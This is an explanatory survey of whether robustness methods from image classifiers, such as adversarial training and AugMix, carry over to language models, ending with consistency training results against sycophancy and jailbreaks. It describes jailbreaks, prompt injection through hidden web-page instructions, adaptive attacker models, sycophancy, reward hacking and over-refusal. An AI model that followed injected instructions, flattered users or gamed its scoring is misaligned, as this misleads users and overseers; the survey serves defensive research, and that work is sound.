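# Whether robustness methods developed on image classifiers carry over to large general-purpose models

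## Image robustness methods, and what it means for them to carry over

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Research on it developed around image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too slight for a person to notice could make such a program mislabel a picture. In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark that ranks defences against such changes, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues count more than 3,000 papers on the topic.

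Large general-purpose models write text, read documents and operate software. Like image classifiers, they fail on inputs designed to make them fail, and the obvious first step is to adapt the methods that worked on images. Those methods depend on particular properties of images, so it is hard to judge an adaptation without knowing which ones.

### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and airplanes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier, a neural network, puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and returns a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest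 probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers used in the arithmetic, to lower the loss, a score that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct class.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers count only perturbations, changes that should leave the right answer the same, because swapping a photo of a cat for one of a dog would change the right answer too. On CIFAR-10, they mostly settled on the rule that no colour value may change by more than 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can raise or lower all 3,072 values in an image by up to eight steps each, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

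Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define an adversarial example by two conditions on a perturbation δ added to a picture *x*. The most probable class for *x* + δ must differ from the correct one, and the size of δ must not exceed ε, here 8/255. Size is the largest change to any single number in the picture (the L∞ norm).

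Changing each input by eight steps out of 255 can matter because the small effects add up. A simple classifier might multiply each of 3,072 inputs by a weight and add up the results to get a score for "cat". An attacker who knows the weights can lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one, so that each change lowers the score. If the weights average 0.01 in size, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by about 0.02, because its effects mostly cancel out.

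If that score is the log-odds of cat against dog, lowering it by 0.96 divides the odds by 2.6, so a classifier that gave "cat" 70% now gives it 47%. The shift grows with the number of inputs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and with the same average weight, changing each by 4/255, half the limit, moves the score by almost 24.

Real networks are not linear, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that over distances this short they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. There are other explanations, and nobody has settled the matter. Salvatore and colleagues' explanation concerns the dimension of the set of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. The effect itself is not in doubt. An ordinary network on RobustBench correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures, and none of them under attack at 8/255.

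### Training on the worst case

The defence that has lasted is adversarial training: attack the model during training and teach it to answer the attacks correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had an early version. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), gave it the form that most later work builds on:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

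*L* is the loss of the network *f*, with weights θ, on the altered picture *x* + δ, whose correct class is still *y*. The inner "max" gives the highest loss that any permitted perturbation δ can cause. The 𝔼 averages this loss over the training pictures, and the outer "min" means that the weights are adjusted to make the average low. Without the inner "max" and the δ, the formula describes ordinary training.

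The hard part is the "max". Finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard in most practical cases, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out, which means that no known method does it in reasonable time for networks of useful size. Madry and colleagues approximated it with a search that follows the gradient:

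1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the limit around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. For each of the 3,072 values, this tells whether a small increase would raise the loss or lower it.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original or has left the range from 0 to 1.
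5. Repeat from step 2, often ten times during training and more often when testing.

This search is usually called projected gradient descent, after the projection in step 4. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the picture the search found, using the original label. Because the weights have changed, the next round needs a new search. With ten steps per picture, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. This is a lot of computation but still practical, because the gradient is informative enough for ten steps to get close to the worst case among an enormous number of permitted pictures.

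### What a robust accuracy figure means

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Image researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything, including the model's weights, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the threat model.

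A search that finds no harmful perturbation has not shown that none exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this in their instructions for users. When they attack an adversarially trained network on 50 pictures with a plain gradient search, it still classifies 58% of them correctly. Two better-tuned searches lower that to 52% for the same network. The benchmark therefore runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods, on every entry, and also records any lower figure that outside testers achieve.

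A robust accuracy figure also applies only to the perturbation limit at which it was measured. For one small network design, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

### How far images have come

On April 2, 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%. The table shows how the record has changed over time, dating each record by the year of the entry that set it.

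| Year of the entry | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top result from 2024 was still first on the benchmark's software page in a copy dated May 22, 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, ranks the same model first. The best score on this leaderboard rose by almost 22 points in the two years after Madry's entry and by about 8 in the following four, and it has not risen since.

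The April ranking does not include every strong result. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% accuracy on unaltered pictures for a model that is not on the list. The robust accuracy is the team's own measurement with AutoAttack, and caution about such figures is reasonable. MeanSparse, an add-on to the leading network, is now in second place. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a more suitable attack cut that to 73.10%, below the score of the network it was supposed to improve. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, further down the list, have robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%.

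RobustBench also excludes models that use randomness when they answer or run an optimisation on each input, because these features often make the gradient search harder without making the model much more robust. Its results therefore mostly cover adversarial training and provide little evidence about defences that average over randomly altered copies of an input.

Much of the later gain came from more training data. The 2024 leader trained on an extra 300 million synthetic pictures, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. Wu and colleagues found that training their smaller network on nine generated pictures for every original photograph, rather than the originals alone, raised its accuracy against a 40-step gradient search from 56.85% to 73.77%.

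Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so users lose accuracy even if nobody attacks the model. Papers tend to leave this out. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with ordinary models, which had no such training. The robust models average 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.50%. Part of that gap reflects older and weaker designs, so Bunzel also matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, which reduced the gap to 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the matched gap is 17.5 points.

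After more than a decade, the best entry on the standard leaderboard still misclassifies about one image in four when the images are altered in ways people barely see, even though the task has only ten classes. Adversarial training has raised accuracy on these altered images well above zero, to 73.71%, but it has not solved the problem it was designed for. Any hopes for larger models should be set against this baseline.

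### Attackers and bad weather

Pictures also change without an attacker. A camera shakes, fog comes in, or a phone saves the photograph rotated. This is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. Fog isn't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses, so the natural measure is average accuracy on foggy pictures rather than the maximum loss over possible changes.

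Training for the worst case sometimes helps with milder changes too. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training helps on average across a standard set of corruptions such as blur and noise, but they also give an example where it hurts. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, the ordinary network scores 74.4%, while three adversarially trained networks score 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog washes out contrast across the whole picture and moves many values much further than 8/255, so a guarantee within that small limit does not apply.

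The same caution applies to text. If a language model gives consistent answers when users make typing errors, that is evidence of robustness to some distribution shift, but it doesn't measure robustness to a person who tries a thousand wordings to find one that makes the model fail.

### What changes with language models

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and uses these embeddings to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a narrow sense, the model is a classifier run repeatedly, with many thousands of tokens as its classes, compared with ten classes in CIFAR-10. It also has a loss and gradients, which is why the image methods first seemed likely to carry over.

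A model trained on large amounts of text learns to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further, using example answers and ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions, tries to be helpful and declines harmful requests. The result is an aligned model, meaning one trained to behave as its developer intends. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads on someone's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to do something else. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but is usually the victim of prompt injection. For both, researchers mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal.

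Madry's formula relies on four conditions that images meet: δ can be added to *x*, δ can be bounded by ε, the output can be compared with a known answer *y*, and the "max" is feasible to compute. Each condition is harder to meet with text.

The most basic assumption is that a small change can be added to the input. A colour value of 0.50 can become 0.51, and the result is still a picture. Text is made of discrete tokens, with nothing between one and the next. A model's embeddings are continuous, so the gradient exists, but a small step along it usually produces a vector that matches no token, which a user cannot type. A search over real text therefore has to replace whole tokens, using the gradient as a rough guide to which replacements to try.

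*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why image attacks were given a limit on pixel changes. The right label depends on the picture, so an attack is interesting only if it leaves the content alone, and the limit is a crude way to ensure that. A language model's harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so an attacker may write a long story, adopt a role or spread a request over many turns, and no limit on distance from an "original" prompt rules this out. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. The usual image limit of 8/255 was always artificial, because no real attacker has to respect it, but it lets researchers rank the defences tested under it. They often can't rank jailbreak defences that were tested against different collections of prompts.

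Open-ended replies also have no known answer *y*. Each CIFAR-10 picture has one label, so a program can count the errors, but people disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Early studies searched replies for stock phrases of refusal, and later ones mostly use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless, and that an attack can mislead the judge along with the model under test. Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which such judges often do only slightly better than guessing. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also needs measuring, because a model that refuses everything is useless despite its perfect safety score. It is the counterpart of the accuracy that image models lose, but there is no fixed test set to measure it on. Success is probably easier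 to judge when the attacker wants a definite action, such as making an assistant send an email, because researchers can check whether it happened.

The remaining problem is that attacks are harder to search for in text than in images. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attack only 20 tokens long has 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, and each further token multiplies that number by 100,000. Images also have an astronomical number of candidates, but the gradient guides the search through them in ten steps. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues described automated searches on text as close to random search and wrote that skilled people still found better attacks than programs did. Adversarial training has to repeat its search as the model changes, so a slow search means that following the recipe exactly takes a great deal of computation. A weak search also makes a defence look stronger in testing than it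 is. The plain search did this in the 50-picture demonstration, and on text the overestimate could be much larger than the six points seen there.

Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, fall between image classifiers and text-only language models. They use an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into embeddings for the language model. An attacker who controls the picture has continuous inputs and useful gradients, much as on CIFAR-10. Limiting pixel changes also makes sense if the attacker wants the picture to pass as ordinary. However, it is as unclear which replies count as harmful as it is for text-only models.

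### Three things that can carry over

People who say that image robustness "carries over" may mean that a method, a set of trained weights or a lesson does, and each claim needs different evidence.

A method is a procedure that can be applied anew to a different kind of model. Adversarial training carries over if developers can generate attacks on a language model, train it to answer them properly, and thereby lower the attack success rate. The test has to include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and it has to measure any increase in over-refusal and loss of ability. A lower success rate on the attacks used in training would be weak evidence that the method carries over.

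Robustness can carry over through trained weights. A developer can build an image encoder already adversarially trained on images into a multimodal model, without repeating that training on the whole system. Researchers then need to measure whether the encoder's stability holds once a language model interprets its output. Even if it holds completely, it would not protect against jailbreaks typed as text.

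A lesson is a finding from image research, such as that a weak attack makes a poor defence look good. It can apply without any transfer of code or weights. Lessons may be the most portable of the three, and they can hold where a method fails, since much of the image research records defences failing repeatedly under better attacks. They are also the easiest to stretch too far, because an analogy between a blurred image and a deceptive request sounds plausible but is seldom backed by measurements.

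The word "transfer" causes some confusion here because in the security literature it usually describes an attack, where a perturbation computed on one model also works on another. For example, RobustBench lists a 2021 defence that added a new component to an existing robust network. The combined model had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. When testers also tried perturbations computed on the underlying network, accuracy dropped to 64.20%, lower than the 66.56% that the underlying network manages without the addition. The attack transferred very well, but the test didn't measure whether the defence would carry over to a different kind of model.

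## Rotations, noise and training for consistent answers

Adversarial training needs an attack inside the training loop. Image researchers also have methods that take less compute and need only plainly harmless changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or a little noise. One of these led directly to a method that trains language models to stop agreeing with users' mistakes and to refuse disguised harmful requests.

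### Three uses for a harmless change

The simplest use of rotations and noise is data augmentation. The developer adds rotated, shifted or noisy copies of the training images, gives each copy the label of its original, and trains as usual.

Predicting rotation can also serve as an extra training task. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) turned each training picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle as well as the class. This requires no extra hand labelling because the angle is already known. A network might recognise a zebra from its stripes alone, but it needs the animal's shape to tell which way up it is. On CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial noise, blur, weather and compression, the extra task raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9% without lowering accuracy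 on unaltered pictures.

Rotation prediction also helped against adversarial attacks. Adding it to adversarial training at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 raised accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack from 44.8% to 50.4%. Both figures are probably too high, because that attack is weaker than AutoAttack, which did not exist yet. Adding rotation prediction to a stronger form of adversarial training raised accuracy by only 1.22 points.

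A developer can also penalise the network when it gives different answers to altered copies of the same picture. This is consistency training, the idea that researchers later applied to language.

### The worst of 775 rotations

Augmentation should at least protect against rotation itself. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* by letting an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all, and counted a picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

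| Training | Unaltered pictures | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| On the worst of ten random versions | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Random augmentation helped with random rotations but hardly at all with the worst rotation for each picture. It did much better on CIFAR-10, where it raised worst-case accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90%. Worst-of-ten training, a crude version of Madry's min-max formula, generates ten random versions of each picture and uses the one with the highest loss. It multiplied training time by about six. Combined with a majority vote over random copies of the test picture, it reached 56% worst-case accuracy on ImageNet.

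Adversarial training against small pixel changes did not help here. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way got 6.02% accuracy in the worst case, about as bad as the ordinary network.

Following the gradient also worked poorly for finding attacks. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a search with 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.69%, while ten random guesses brought it down to 20.13%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the search gets stuck on them. This hardly matters for rotations, because an attack consists of only three numbers and a tester can try a fine grid of them, but text can't be searched this way.

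### AugMix and its consistency loss

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, is the standard test for milder damage. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet test pictures at five strengths each. For each corruption, testers add up a network's error rates over the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of these 15 ratios as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better.

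Training on the 15 corruptions would defeat the purpose, because networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on and then fail on others. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore used only operations that do not overlap with the test:

1. Apply between one and three random operations, such as a rotation, to the original picture. Do this three times, independently.
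2. Blend the three results with random weights.
3. Blend the outcome with the original picture, again with a random weight.

The blending keeps the picture from drifting too far from the original. Two runs give two altered copies, and the loss compares the network's class probabilities for all three pictures:

$$L(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}}; p_1; p_2)$$

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_{\text{orig}} + p_1 + p_2)$$

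*L* is the ordinary loss on the original picture, and λ is the weight of the penalty. *M* is the average of the three sets of probabilities. KL measures how far a set *p* is from *M* by summing *p* ln(*p*/*M*) over the classes.

Suppose a network with two classes gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the original picture and 70% and 50% on the two copies. The average is 70%, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and the penalty is their mean, 0.068. If the network gave "cat" 70% all three times, the penalty would be zero, even if the picture showed a dog. The penalty rewards only agreement, so training relies on *L* to make the agreed answer correct.

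On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4. Unlike adversarial training, it also lowered the error on unaltered pictures, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Most of the gain comes from the variety of the copies. For one network design on corrupted CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error of 26.9% with standard training, 26.2% with adversarial training, 13.1% with the blended copies alone and 11.2% with the blended copies and the consistency penalty.

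### Real photographs and the role of data

All these corruptions are artificial edits to existing pictures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether networks that cope with edited pictures also cope with unedited ones from a new source. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs of the same classes that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

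Better networks score higher on every test set, so a high score on new photographs may only mean that a network is good in general. Taori and colleagues corrected for this with a measure they named effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the accuracy on the shifted test that ordinary models with the same acc₁ typically reach. If ordinary networks with 75% accuracy on ImageNet usually get 63% on ImageNetV2, a network that gets 75% on ImageNet and 65% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 2 points.

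Robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Only larger and more diverse training data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help much. In the best case, an extra 300 million images reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, but another network trained on the same images gained nothing.

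There are large exceptions. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a combination of AugMix with another augmentation method had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7. Artificial changes may well help when the natural shift resembles them, for instance when both alter texture but not shape. But a high score on ImageNet-C is not evidence of general robustness.

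CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million web images paired with their captions, brought much bigger gains on natural shifts. Most ImageNet models lose 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses 6. To find the cause, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the captions and another on the class labels of the same pictures. The captions gave no extra robustness. Fang and colleagues also ruled out the size of the training set, the form of the loss and the use of text prompts at test time, which left the diversity of the images as the main cause.

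Part of this robustness may come from having seen similar pictures in training. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's advantage does not extend to other kinds of robustness test, and suggests that CLIP's training data may contain pictures much like those in the natural test sets. However, *Feature contamination* (2024) cites controlled experiments in which CLIP kept a large part of its robustness after researchers removed such pictures from training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on different mixtures of photographs and renditions. The mixture strongly affected robustness to stylised pictures but barely affected robustness to natural ones, which fits the view that a model is robust to the kinds of variation in its training data.

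Augmentation may have less to add to general-purpose models, because the largest gain on natural shifts came from broad data, which these models already have. Broad data still leaves gaps. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether multimodal models can tell if a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, much like the rotation-prediction task from 2019, and describes even this four-way choice as a challenge for frontier models of the time.

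### What stands in for rotation in text

A developer can rotate any picture by any angle with one formula and know without looking that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. No operation on sentences has all of these properties. Reversing the word order destroys the meaning. Swapping a word for a near-synonym often preserves it, but somebody has to check, because "how do I kill a Python process" and "how do I slaughter a python" are different questions.

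Paraphrase is the most natural substitute for rotation, but a person or another language model has to write each new version, and testers have no grid of 775 paraphrases to search for the worst one. Formatting changes, such as writing the options of a question as "A." or "(a)", are closer to rotation because a simple program can make them and they rarely alter the meaning. However, they cover little of what users and attackers vary. Separately, some defences paraphrase a prompt or split it into different tokens at run time.

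Adding noise to embeddings is the counterpart of adding noise to pixels. NEFTune (Jain et al., 2023) adds small random numbers to the embeddings of the training text during fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues wanted to improve a model's answers in conversation and reported that the method did so. The procedure therefore carried over, but this result isn't evidence that it makes models more robust.

Another substitute is to add text around the question, such as an opinion from the user or a role-play story. This works as an augmentation because a program can add the text without changing the question. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for self-consistency, takes this approach to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers measure sycophancy by changing only the preference the user states and recording how much the answer changes.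 The paper suggests similar objectives for inconsistency across paraphrases.

### Consistency training against sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the idea to four of Google's open Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each training pair has a clean prompt, which is a plain question or request, and a wrapped prompt, which adds an opinion or a jailbreak to it. The model already behaves well on the clean prompt, and training is meant to make it behave the same way on the wrapped one. The researchers compared two ways of doing this.

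Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the model's replies. The current model answers the clean prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes it to give that answer, *y*, to the wrapped prompt:

$$\ell_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid p_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<i}\big)$$

Activation consistency training (ACT) is Irpan and colleagues' own method, and it works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the prompt:

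$$\ell_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at token *t* and layer *l*, and θ_init stands for the weights before training. Because the clean side uses θ_init, it is a fixed target, and training changes only the wrapped side.

Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4" and the wrapped prompt puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of it. The model picks B with 90% probability on the clean prompt but only 40% on the wrapped one. (These numbers are invented.) Under BCT, the target is the model's own answer to the clean prompt, B, so the loss on the wrapped prompt is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Once training has raised the probability of B to 90%, the loss is 0.11. BCT doesn't use the correct answer, so if the model had answered A to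 the clean prompt, BCT would have trained it to say A. Similarly, the AugMix penalty is zero when all three predictions are identical, even if they are wrong.

ACT compares activations on the tokens that end both prompts, here the whole original question, and doesn't use the reply. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "2 + 2" in the wrapped prompt can reflect the opinion that precedes it. Suppose two of the activations there are 0.5 and −1.0 for the clean prompt and 0.8 and −0.6 for the wrapped one. The differences, 0.3 and 0.4, contribute 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 to the squared distance, which ACT averages over all layers and all shared tokens. The loss leaves out the tokens of the opinion because they have no counterpart in the clean prompt. If the opinion came at the very end, the shared ending would be little more than an end marker, and ACT would have almost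 no activations to compare.

The next table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

| Model | Before | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

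The two methods did about equally well, with gains of 10 to 15 points on the Gemma models and at most 3 on Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with. Accuracy on plain MMLU questions changed little. The largest losses were 2.5 points for Gemini and 2.4 for the smallest Gemma, both after ACT.

The jailbreak results show larger gains and larger drawbacks. For training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The table below gives their figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The middle columns give attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, and the last two show how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful.

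| Training | ClearHarm (attacks) | WildguardTest (attacks) | XSTest (answered) | WildJailbreak (answered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT nearly eliminated the jailbreaks in the ClearHarm test, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from one in fifty. The size of the increase in over-refusal is uncertain because the two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 prompts. The increase would be smaller on ordinary traffic, where few requests look harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would fix the over-refusal, but they did not test this. BCT was less effective on Gemma 3 4B, where it reduced the success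 rate of ClearHarm attacks from 88.8% to 33.7%.

They argue that a model should learn from its own fresh answers because answers from older models go stale. The sycophancy experiments support this: training Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. The jailbreak experiments don't support it, because a model trained on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older, refused far fewer harmless requests than the model trained with BCT, though it also let more attacks through.

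Gemini itself labelled replies as harmful or harmless, and its labels matched the researchers' on 91% of a sample they had chosen to be difficult. A larger limitation is that all the jailbreaks were fixed in advance. Some were of kinds not used in training, but nobody designed an attack against the trained models, so the 2.9% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

### Follow-ups in 2026

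Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, filled part of that gap. They worried that a model trained on a fixed set of answers memorises the wording of the training prompts. In their version, the model writes its own reply to the wrapped prompt at every training step, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, scores each token:

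$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_{\text{clean}})$$

In the 2 + 2 example, the model answers A with 60% probability when the prompt includes the opinion, and the frozen copy gives A 10%. The score for A is ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, and training makes A less likely. The score for B is ln(0.4/0.9), or −0.81, and training makes B more likely. Models trained this way gave the user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time, compared with 11.2% after BCT and 15.4% before any training. The method also largely avoided the drops in ability that BCT sometimes caused, one of which was 28 points on a mathematics test.

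Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, and their method still blocked close to 99% of the attacks. The attack was adaptive, but the test was limited to 100 harmful requests and one small attacker with a fixed training budget, and image defences that passed harder tests have later failed.

Training for consistency can also reinforce bad behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same methods reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but increased sycophancy. The increase was largest in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and nearly absent in instruction-tuned ones. The proposed explanation is that sycophancy is already a consistent habit, so training for consistency strengthens it. Irpan and colleagues had anticipated this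 risk and filtered their data so that the model started from safe answers.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same data with four methods: BCT, ACT, a reinforcement-learning method, and one that compares attention, meaning how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The attention method comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which also applied consistency training to problems other than sycophancy and jailbreaks, such as long, hostile conversations. All four methods made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint such as "I believe the answer is B".

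Earlier tests had used only wrong hints, and Gupta and colleagues added correct ones. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. Whether this is a fault is debatable. A bare hint contains no argument, the untrained models had followed both right and wrong hints more than half the time, and every one of the training losses is lowest when the model ignores the hint. But a user who says "I believe the answer is B" is sometimes a doctor or the author of the code in question. A person's opinion often adds information about the answer, whereas rotating a photograph never adds information about what it shows, so full invariance is a questionable goal for opinions even though it is the right one for rotations.

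The position of the hint also mattered. In training, every hint came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues compared hints that Llama had followed at similar rates before this training, ACT removed 82% of the influence of wrong hints placed before the answer options and 17% of the influence of those placed after them. BCT made Llama follow wrong hints at the very end of the prompt more than it had before training. Only the reinforcement-learning method on Llama was much less sensitive to position. Image networks show the same weakness when they train on one kind of blur and fail on another, which is why AugMix kept its test corruptions out of training. The original BCT recipe varied the position of the hint, which probably helps, although Gupta and colleagues found that training with several positions changes the positions at which the protection works.

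They also examined a small group of attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that were already known to carry information from the hint to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values without the hint corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that hints still caused after training, which was similar to the effect in the untrained models. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had left the route from the hint to the answer in place, and a hint in a position that training had not covered could still affect the answer through it.

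## Adversarial training on attacks written as text

Consistency training mostly relies on opinions and jailbreaks that somebody wrote in advance. Adversarial training has to search for new attacks as the model changes. For a language model that should refuse harmful requests, the nearest equivalent of Madry's formula is roughly this:

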